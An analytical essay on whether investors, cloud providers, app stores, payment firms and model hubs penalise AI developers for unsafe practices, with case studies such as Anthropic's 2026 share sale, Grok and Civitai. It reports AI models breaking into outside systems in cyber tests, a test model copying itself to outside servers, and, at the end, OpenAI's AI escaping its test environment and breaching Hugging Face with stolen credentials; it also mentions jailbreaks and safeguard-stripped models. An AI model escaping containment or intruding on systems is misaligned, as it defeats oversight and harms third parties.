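3. She matched those topics to the seven kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from existing frameworks. Four kinds produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.
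4. For each US share, she estimated how strongly its price moved with unexpected changes in each measure.
5. She compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

In simplified form, the fourth step estimates β in the equation

r = a + β · u + e

Here r is the share's return on a given day, u is the surprise in that day's AI-risk news, a is the share's average return without a surprise, and e covers everything else. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise by 2 percent when u is 1 percent, while one with a β of −1 tends to fall by 1 percent.

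Only misinformation had a reliable effect. After adjustment for standard explanations of stock returns, shares with a high β for misinformation news earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than shares with a low β, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year. The result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of one of the main tests, which varied the period used to estimate β, the adjustments and the treatment of industries.

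The label is misleading, though, because the measure peaked mainly during news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore reads a rise in the measure as a sign that policy has become clearer. High-β shares do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes more uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. Companies with high investment rates also tended to have high βs, which fits this reading because uncertain rules make large investments riskier. But Shen reached this interpretation by examining the news after finding the pattern, so the interpretation is less certain than the pattern.

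The result provides little evidence about whether investors penalise careless developers. Shen could not test the repository's category for failures of AI systems, which covers much of what the frontier safety standards address, because it produced no usable news measure. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private companies throughout the period. β measures sensitivity to news, so a developer that kept its Seoul commitments could have the same β as one that broke them.

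Shen's method looks for extra returns shared by many sensitive companies, so it would miss a market penalty that lowered unsafe companies' share prices without raising their expected returns. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can spread the risk that one of them has an accident, so theory predicts no extra return for bearing it. The expected cost of an accident should still lower the share price. For example, a 1 percent chance each year of losing $100 billion costs shareholders $1 billion a year on average, so a well-informed buyer would pay less for the shares.

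### Share prices after an AI incident

An event study can look for a penalty at a single company. It measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a developer's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market and the market falls 1 percent, the shares should fall about 1.5 percent. If they fall 5 percent on the day of an incident, the abnormal return is −3.5 percent. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be a loss of $35 billion.

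*Whose Risks Count?* (Jiang et al., 2026) matches AI incidents to securities filings and finds that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. One explanation is that the disclosure had already led investors to lower the price. Suppose a share is worth $100 without an incident and $90 after one, and the company discloses a 20 percent chance of an incident. Investors who believe this will pay $98, so an incident causes a fall of about 8 percent. If they had thought an incident impossible, the fall would be 10 percent. In this case, part of the penalty comes when the company discloses the risk, before any incident.

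Other explanations are less encouraging. Companies that disclose more may be larger, so one incident matters less to them. A warning may also protect a company from some shareholder lawsuits, which would reduce the cost of an incident without making it less likely. In that case, a developer could soften the market's reaction by listing more risks without changing its safety practices.

*Whose Risks Count?* cites work by Chincholikar and Chawla, who found that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in their later securities filings. An investor who relies on those filings could easily miss the evidence needed to judge whether a company has learned from its mistakes.

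### Anthropic's prospectus and share sale

The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus was unusually long, taking up more than 90 of about 300 pages. It had 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, and that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It called its own safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had circumvented them before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, which makes the company an exception to the silence that Chincholikar and Chawla found.

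Other warnings concerned politics. Anthropic said its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and Nolan lists nationalisation as another political risk. Investors had to consider that Anthropic's models might cause harm and that the government might punish the company for keeping a safety limit.

Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may have expected investors to dislike such sacrifices. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, argues that the prospectus describes how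 AI could harm shareholders but leaves out much of the harm it could do to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is partly a complaint about what securities law requires.

Investors bought despite the warnings. Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Radar Digital gives $93.5 billion, 15 percent more, which probably includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

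| Date in November 2026 | Price per share |
|---|---|
| 18th, offer price | $83 |
| 19th, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19th, highest price | $114.99 |
| 19th, close | Just over $97 |
| 20th, after a fall of 8.5 percent | About $89 |

The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Its shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell the next day, but this was during a bad week for technology shares, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had become worried about safety.

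The sale shows that a developer can describe its safeguards as incomplete and still raise a record sum, but not that investors ignored safety. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. Anthropic's leaders had talked publicly about catastrophic risk for years, so many investors had probably taken it into account before the prospectus appeared. Some may have accepted the risk because they expected very large profits.

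Investors may also have little reason to demand a higher return for bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. A disaster that destroyed much of the economy would ruin most of an investor's other holdings too, so selling Anthropic's shares would offer little protection. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the higher return. An ordinary lawsuit that costs Anthropic $10 billion may therefore affect its share price more than a small chance of human extinction.

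### What shareholders can vote on

Investors who hold shares in many companies have a reason to vote for safety work at an AI developer when skipping it would hurt their other holdings. Suppose a fund owns 5 percent of every listed company, and a developer skips some safety work. This raises the developer's value by $10 billion but lowers the value of other listed companies by $15 billion. The fund gains $500 million on its shares in the developer and loses $750 million on its other shares. Selling the developer's shares would not recover the loss, but the fund could propose or support a shareholder resolution asking the developer to do the work.

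Shareholder resolutions in the United States are usually advisory, so a board can decline to act on one that passes. They still put pressure on directors who need shareholders' votes to keep their seats. Anthropic's directors face much less of this pressure. The company's prospectus describes several classes of shares with different powers.

| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
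| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

If every public shareholder supported a resolution for a yearly outside audit and the founders opposed it, the resolution would get at most 49.9 percent of the vote and fail. Public shareholders also have no say over the directors the trust elects. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to be independent, to have no financial interest in the company and to include experts in AI safety. The trustees could insist on an audit that investors opposed, or refuse one that investors wanted. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule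 the trust, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The same rules can protect safety work from investors who prefer faster growth. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their interests against responsible AI development. If they did, the legal structure that gives the company freedom to be careful would lower its share price.

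Public shareholders who dislike Anthropic's safety record can still sell. Selling matters most if the company needs to raise more money, which it has warned it may have to do sooner than expected. To raise another $50 billion at $83 a share, it would have to issue about 602 million shares. If sellers had pushed the price down by 10 percent, it would have to issue about 669 million. The founders would then have a smaller claim on the company's future profits, but their Class F share would still carry 50.1 percent of the vote.

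## Cloud providers, model hubs, app stores and payment firms

Anthropic's public shareholders can't force it to accept an audit, but the companies that run and distribute AI products can stop a product within days. Like a bank's short-term lenders, they supply things the developer needs all the time, such as computers to train and run its models and ways to reach users and collect their money.

### What each host controls

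Training clouds rent developers the thousands of chips used to build a model. Cloud marketplaces, such as Microsoft Azure's, resell finished models to businesses. Model hubs such as Hugging Face let people download open-weight models. App stores distribute chatbots to phones, and payment firms let users pay by card.

| Host | Typical grounds for refusal | How fast it can act | Where the developer can go instead |
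|---|---|---|---|
| Training cloud | Breach of its terms of service or the law | At once, by closing the account | The few other companies with enough chips |
| Cloud marketplace | Poor results in its own safety tests | Before or after it lists the model | Direct sales, or another marketplace |
| Model hub | Breach of its content policy, such as a ban on malicious code | At once, but only for its own copy | Another hub, or the developer's own website |
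| App store | Breach of its guidelines, such as a ban on offensive content | Days or weeks, often when it reviews an update | A website, or the other main store |
| Payment firm | A type of business it considers too risky | Days | Another processor, bank transfers or cryptocurrency |

Losing its training cloud would hurt a frontier developer most, but it would also hurt the cloud provider. Oracle, for example, depends so heavily on OpenAI's business that it could hardly afford to cut OpenAI off. There seems to be no public case of a cloud company refusing computing power to a frontier developer because of the developer's safety practices. A developer could survive leaving a marketplace much more easily, since most large companies are now willing to use models hosted directly by the developer.

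### Cloud companies as regulators' helpers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for using cloud companies to oversee AI developers. It compares them to banks, which must identify their customers and look into suspicious payments. A cloud company could protect model weights from theft, keep records of who uses its chips, check what developers say about their models, and deny service to those who break the rules.

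Clouds already have some of the information they would need, because they bill for it. They can estimate the size of a training run like this:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. After 150 days it has done about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model. The cloud provider could work this out without seeing the developer's code or data. It could probably also tell training from ordinary use of a finished model, because the two put different loads on the chips and the network between them.

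But the size of a training run is little guide to whether the developer followed a safety standard. Heim and colleagues explain that a cloud provider cannot check whether a developer ran a particular safety test without looking at the developer's code and data, which most customers would refuse to allow. They hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even from the owner of the machine, will eventually let developers prove such things without revealing anything else. Until then, a cloud provider that wanted to enforce the Seoul commitments would need other evidence, such as an outside audit.

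Enforcement would also be crude. A cloud provider can easily close a customer's account, but in 2024 it could not block a particular model without inspecting what the customer was running. It might therefore have to stop a developer's harmless products along with the dangerous one. A developer could avoid attention by splitting its work between several providers, or move to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues want governments to coordinate and providers to share information with each other, but they leave much of the detail to later research.

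Most of the proposal depends on governments setting legal rules that cloud providers would help enforce, much as supervisors used bank licences to spread the Basel standards. The paper also suggests that cloud providers could write safety conditions into their own terms of service without waiting for a government. A provider that did this alone would risk losing customers to competitors, and several providers acting together might violate antitrust law.

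The paper aimed to build on rules from President Biden's executive order, which told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule on identifying customers.

### Microsoft's tests of Grok

Microsoft has gone further as a reseller of models than any cloud provider seems to have gone as a supplier of chips. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Microsoft planned to offer it on Azure, but Microsoft's red team reported safety problems described as "ugly". *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Microsoft then gave the model only to selected customers in a private preview instead of launching it fully.

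Microsoft offered Grok 4 more widely after the trials described in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. On its product page, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft warned customers that the model was "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated for direct sale on Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Microsoft advised customers to add its content filter and run their own tests.

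The warning for a later version is blunter. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* calls the model "less safe" than others on offer and reports a significantly higher success rate for jailbreaks. Customers must now use the filter and add safety instructions to the model. Microsoft admits these measures will probably not remove all the risks, but still sells the model to any Azure customer.

A buyer learns much more from these warnings than from a certificate for procedures, because Microsoft tested the model and compared it with competing models. Microsoft also accepted a delay in selling a well-known product. But the delay did not make xAI match other developers on safety, since its later model was still behind theirs. Those developers were improving their models too, so xAI may have improved Grok in the meantime without catching up.

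Microsoft's main condition also applies to its customers rather than to xAI. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a safety requirement for the company that adapts an AI model can lead the original developer to do less safety work. xAI could similarly decide that Microsoft's filter makes some of its own safety work unnecessary. On the product pages, Microsoft relies on its own evaluations and doesn't claim that xAI failed to meet the Seoul commitments or any other published standard.

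### Apple's demands on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and some children and posting them on X. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). They argued that the apps broke the stores' existing terms. Apple's terms, for example, forbid content that is "offensive" or "just plain creepy" (MacRumors, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, 2026).

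Apple said little in public but was already putting pressure on xAI. It described what happened in a letter to the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives the sequence:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its guidelines, and asked for a plan to moderate content.
2. xAI submitted an update. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
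3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had mostly fixed its problems but Grok had not.
4. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
5. xAI made more changes, and Apple approved a later version.

During these weeks xAI limited image editing to paying users, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some countries. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the limits by rewording their prompts.

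Short of removing Grok, Apple could reject its updates, which would stop xAI from improving the iPhone app but leave existing users with a working product. xAI had strong reasons to cooperate, since many people use Grok on their phones. But senators and foreign regulators were pressing xAI at the same time, so Apple's threat to remove the app may not have been the main cause of the changes. Apple also kept the threat private, so other developers could not learn at the time that it was willing to remove a famous chatbot.

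Grok was still in Apple's and Google's app stores in December 2026, after the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued its owner, SpaceX, over sexualised images. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) argues that the stores profit from the apps they should be policing. She cites an investigation that put Apple and Google's combined revenue from apps that can undress people in photos at $3.9 billion. Much of that money probably has nothing to do with such images, because the category includes Grok, which people also use for many other things. Sherman campaigns for stricter action against the stores, but the conflict of interest she describes is real, because a store that takes a share of an app's sales loses money when it removes the app.

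### Apple's removal of Talkie

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an app by the Chinese AI developer MiniMax that lets people chat with invented characters. ABC News in Australia and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had gathered accounts from parents who found sexual and abusive conversations between the characters and their children. After the reporters asked Apple for comment, it took the app down worldwide and gave sexual content as the reason, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Talkie was still on Google Play that week, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

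Apple's removal of Talkie would have hurt MiniMax more two years earlier. Talkie and its Chinese version brought in over 60 percent of the company's income in 2024, according to *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026), but MiniMax has since turned to coding models for businesses and other products. The company can also still reach Talkie's users through a website.

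MiniMax is one of the Seoul signatories that METR lists as having published no safety framework. Apple could have checked that list at any time, but it carried MiniMax's app Talkie in its store despite the missing framework. The app was removed because journalists asked about harm to children.

Apple also has trouble spotting banned features before it approves an app. In October 2026 it changed its guidelines to explicitly forbid "nudify" apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that weeks later Apple removed 19 apps that had hidden such tools from its reviewers, after an investigation found more than 400 suspect apps. If app review can miss a nudify tool, it is unlikely to reveal how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities or protects its model weights.

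Legal pressure may have contributed to Apple's stricter rule. In July, San Francisco's city attorney had sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

### How payment firms changed Civitai

Payment firms forced the largest change. Civitai is a website for sharing image models and generating pictures. Many of its models were small add-on files that let an image generator reproduce a particular person's face and body, and people used them to make pornography of real women without their consent.

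In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. The site looked for a compromise instead. On 20 May it announced that its card processor would stop service three days later, but the processor stopped a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer pay by card for memberships or for "Buzz", the currency they spend to generate images.

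On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. According to its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), specialist payment firms required the removal before they would continue talks, and Civitai had to complete it within the week. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the payment firms were not the only cause. Researchers at the University of Zurich later found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

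Civitai had hoped to resume card payments within a month but did not. It planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers in the meantime. After nine months of talks with processors, it was building a separate site without adult content for customers who wanted to pay by card. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another model-sharing site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

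Civitai was unusually exposed to pressure from payment processors because it sold small purchases to individuals, who mostly expect to pay by card, and few processors accept businesses like it. A frontier developer also has millions of individual subscribers, but its large business customers can pay by bank transfer. If one processor dropped the developer, it would be a valuable client for any other.

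The case also shows that a refusal can be blunt when the company refusing service knows little about the business. The processors did not ask Civitai to moderate its adult content better, and their successors' terms covered a picture of a politician in a suit as well as pornography. A payment firm could enforce a rule such as "no audit, no card payments" just as mechanically, but it would need a reason to adopt one. Processors did not want their names linked to pornography, but a developer's failure to publish a safety framework does not embarrass them in the same way.

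### Hugging Face and the copies that remain

Many of the models that Civitai deleted soon reappeared. Users had organised an archive as soon as they expected the ban, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Uploaders gave them dull names such as "Test model" to avoid notice. A separate website helped people find the new copy of a deleted model.

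The website could match the files by their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash. 404 Media used the researchers' list of deleted models to find the copies, and Hugging Face could have used the hashes to block them. But changing any part of a file changes its hash, so a determined uploader could get past the filter.

Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without the subject's consent. After Transformer sent the company a list of links to models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of them and left the main uploaders' accounts open. One model, which imitated an actress as a teenager, had been online for almost five months. A year later, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when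 asked plainly (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

Hugging Face has been similarly uneven with models that could help hackers. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without safeguards may not be designed for these tasks, but it will often do them on request.

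In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up another version by the same uploader, who claimed that this one refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. The company did not answer questions about why it had treated similar models differently.

The removal affected the uploader, not Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.3. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is another Seoul signatory on METR's list of those with no published framework. A hub that wanted to enforce the commitments would have to refuse the original models of companies like Z.ai. This would be much easier for Hugging Face than checking everything on its site, because at most a few dozen companies make models near the frontier. The site hosts more than 3 million models, and spending an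 hour on each would take 1,500 people a full year.

A refusal would still do Z.ai little harm once the weights were public. The company could publish on its own site or on ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, and anyone who already had a copy could share it. Removal from the biggest hub makes a model harder to find, though, and a large model costs more to store and share than the small files from Civitai. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that serious criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone was different. So a hub can reduce casual misuse but has little leverage over the developer.

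Hubs also respond to pressures unrelated to safety. Hugging Face removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

### When the host owns part of the developer

Refusing to host a developer can cost a cloud provider far more if the provider owns part of that developer. Suppose a provider suspends a developer worth $1 trillion for a month over a broken safety promise, and the developer's value falls by 2 percent, or $20 billion. The provider would lose its share of that $20 billion, plus the $200 million it would normally earn from hosting the developer that month. If the provider also sells a competing model, it might earn an extra $500 million from customers who switch.

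| Type of cloud | Lost hosting profit | Loss on shares | Gain from its own model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $200 million | None | None | −$200 million |
| Owns 10 percent of the developer | $200 million | $2 billion | None | −$2.2 billion |
| Sells a competing model | $200 million | None | $500 million | +$300 million |

A part-owner of an AI developer has a strong reason to overlook the developer's broken promise, while a competitor has a reason to exaggerate it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both part-owners and competitors. Amazon's reason to overlook a broken promise is probably stronger at present, because it would lose about $3 billion on its convertible notes if Anthropic's shares fell by 2 percent.

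Amazon's large stake in Anthropic can also make it cautious, because it would lose a great deal if an accident ruined the company. As a supplier and investor, Amazon could privately ask for safety work without suspending service. But like any other owner, it would mainly want to prevent accidents that cost Anthropic money.

Heim and colleagues worry that a cloud provider and a developer with close financial ties would have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They suggest protecting whistleblowers, adding outside checks, and requiring more independence between cloud providers and their customers. These measures would matter most if governments relied on cloud providers for information, but a developer's insurer or customer would face the same risk of false reports if it relied on the provider.

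When a host has business ties to one AI developer, even a justified refusal to carry a rival's product looks suspicious. *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Musk accused Apple of promoting OpenAI's ChatGPT over Grok in its app store. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone. According to Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store*, X and xAI are now suing Apple, partly over what they call unfair delays in reviewing Grok. A published safety standard could help a host in this position. If Apple required every chatbot developer to have the same outside audit, xAI would find it harder to argue that Apple had singled it out.

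The largest model hub may soon have its own conflict of interest. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more people download and use those models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". That promise makes it hard for the site to turn away developers that ignore a voluntary safety standard.

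## Harm to people outside the contract

Customers, insurers, investors and hosts have a commercial reason to penalise a developer only for harm that costs them something. Most of the disasters that the Seoul commitments address would mainly hurt other people. Suppose a $20 million safety test would reduce expected losses by $5 million for a developer's customers and by $100 million for strangers. Customers would pay at most $5 million more for the tested model, so the developer would lose at least $15 million by running the test, even though society as a whole would gain $85 million. Tsoy's model implies the same for any safeguard that doesn't lower customers' own costs.

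### Accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt strangers

Trout distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million, and gives AI examples of each.

| | Product accident | Non-product accident |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted material |
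| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a customer's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes |

The last example, from 2025, resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

In the simplest economic models of product accidents, buyers know the risk and pay less for a dangerous product. If a power tool causes its average owner $10 in injuries, it sells for $10 less than a safe one. The manufacturer then has a reason to make the tool safe if the fix costs less than $10 per tool, even if nobody can sue. Trout cites the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that market forces can partly or wholly replace liability law in such cases.

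This works less well when buyers can't see the risk. Firms tend to take too little care when customers know little about a product's safety, according to the research Trout reviews. A firm's reputation can make up for some of the missing information, but less so as competition increases. AI developers compete hard and keep much of their safety work private, so market discipline may be weak even when their own customers are the victims.

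People who don't buy from a company can't respond to the risks it imposes on them by paying less for its products. A factory that leaks toxins into a river can charge as much as a clean one if the people downstream aren't its customers. Trout therefore expects liability law to play a much larger role in non-product accidents.

A customer can also suffer harm unrelated to its contract. For example, an agent that escapes from one of OpenAI's tests could attack a hospital that uses OpenAI's models to write letters. If the hospital cancelled its contract, it would lose a useful tool and be just as exposed to the attack. It therefore has little reason to consider that danger when it chooses a supplier, unless it expects many other customers to cancel too.

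Trout's categories leave out deliberate attacks. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital is in much the same position as the victim of a non-product accident, because it had no part in setting the model's price.

### What a bank's creditors leave out

Banking has the same problem. A bank's creditors watch for losses on their own loans, but when a bank fails, businesses lose their credit, workers lose their jobs, and other banks may fail too.

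Suppose a bank's failure would cost its lenders $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. If a risky strategy raises the yearly chance of failure by 2 percentage points, the lenders' expected loss rises by $100 million a year, and they should ask for about that much more in interest. The expected loss to everyone else rises by $1 billion a year. If the strategy earns the bank an extra $300 million a year, the bank can pay the lenders the extra interest and still profit.

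Lenders who expect a rescue will ask for even less. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise never to bail out a critical industry, and that this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

A bank's creditors protect the public better than an AI developer's creditors are likely to. A bank failure hurts both the public and the bank's creditors, so a creditor who keeps the bank solvent also protects the public. An AI developer can injure members of the public and stay profitable, in which case its creditors are repaid in full.

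### Share prices after firms harm customers or strangers

Economists have tested whether markets punish firms more for harming customers than for harming strangers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms that British authorities had penalised for financial misconduct. They measured each firm's reputational loss, meaning the fall in its market value beyond the money it had to pay:

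reputational loss = fall in market value − fine − compensation

Suppose a firm is worth £1 billion and a regulator fines it £2 million. The shares fall by 2 percent more than the wider market explains, so shareholders lose £20 million. The fine accounts for £2 million of this, which leaves a reputational loss of £18 million. Investors presumably expect customers to leave, or lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

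Britain was a good place for this test because investors there usually learned about misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. During the study period, 2001 to January 2011, British regulators normally announced a case only once, when they had finished it and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. In the United States, news of misconduct often comes out over several years, as an investigation leads to a penalty and then to private lawsuits.

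Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements, 83 of which involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, where the amount of compensation was unclear, or where other news could have moved the share price. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering or by manipulating the price of another company's shares.

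The event study covered the day before each announcement to the day after. All figures are averages, as a percentage of the firm's value.

| | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −1.68 | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change beyond fine and compensation | −1.41 | −2.31 | +0.43 |

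Armour and colleagues estimated reputational losses at nearly nine times the fines across all 40 cases, but the losses came entirely from cases where customers or investors were the victims. When third parties were the victims, shares rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The average fine was higher for harm to third parties, so smaller fines can't explain the difference.

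Having to give up a profitable practice probably doesn't explain the firms' loss of value. The study compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that did not, such as failing to protect customers' data, and found no significant difference.

There were only 14 third-party cases, and 29 of the 40 firms were financial companies. Weak money-laundering checks also rarely have visible victims. An AI accident that killed people could frighten a developer's customers in a way these cases did not, even if none of the dead were customers.

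Pollution may be a closer parallel, because it often harms people who live nearby. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant market value after breaking environmental laws. But the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more, which suggests that investors were reacting to the penalties and little else.

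Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the study with the original data and then with more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. In the newer cases, the average legal penalty was higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' market value. If the law provides nearly all the discipline, as these studies suggest, discipline had weakened for a typical offender.

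BP's market value fell by much more than the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost it in clean-up and legal bills. Investors in 2010 didn't know how large those bills would be, and some of the extra fall may reflect fear that they would be larger, so BP is not a clear counterexample. The British study avoids this problem because investors learned the size of the penalty immediately.

### Which AI harms companies disclose to investors

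Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If harm to people outside the contract regularly cost AI companies money, the companies should be warning investors about it in their filings.

*Whose Risks Count?* tests this with 9,001 AI incidents that public databases recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. The researchers used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings in companies' filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder's classifications. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident.

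In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. In 44.5 percent it disclosed the risk both times, and in about 5 percent only afterwards.

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, show the difference. In November 2024 its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet's filings already warned about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, threatening their income. The filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards.

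| Kind of harm | Examples | Share disclosed, all years | Share disclosed, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | False information, security weaknesses, unreliable systems | 67% | 81% |
| Social system harms | Disinformation, damage to news and public information, concentration of power | 2% | 4% |

The share of incidents that companies left out of their filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, but disclosure of social system harms hardly improved. Companies were also less likely to disclose a risk when the harm was spread widely. They left out 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, compared with 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole.

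Almost two thirds of the disclosed incidents that involved AI safety, failures and limitations matched passages in which the company described harm only to itself, such as lawsuits or lost revenue.

The results fit the idea that investors hear about harm to strangers mainly when it threatens profits. But the study covers only what companies disclosed, so some may have left out costs from incidents. The sample also excludes companies that were still private, such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

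The result is more encouraging for cyberattacks and weapons, which are central to the Seoul commitments. They belong to a group of risk types in which only 30 to 42 percent of incidents went undisclosed. Companies seem to think such harms could cost them money.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the AI escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the site's servers. According to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), OpenAI had been evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

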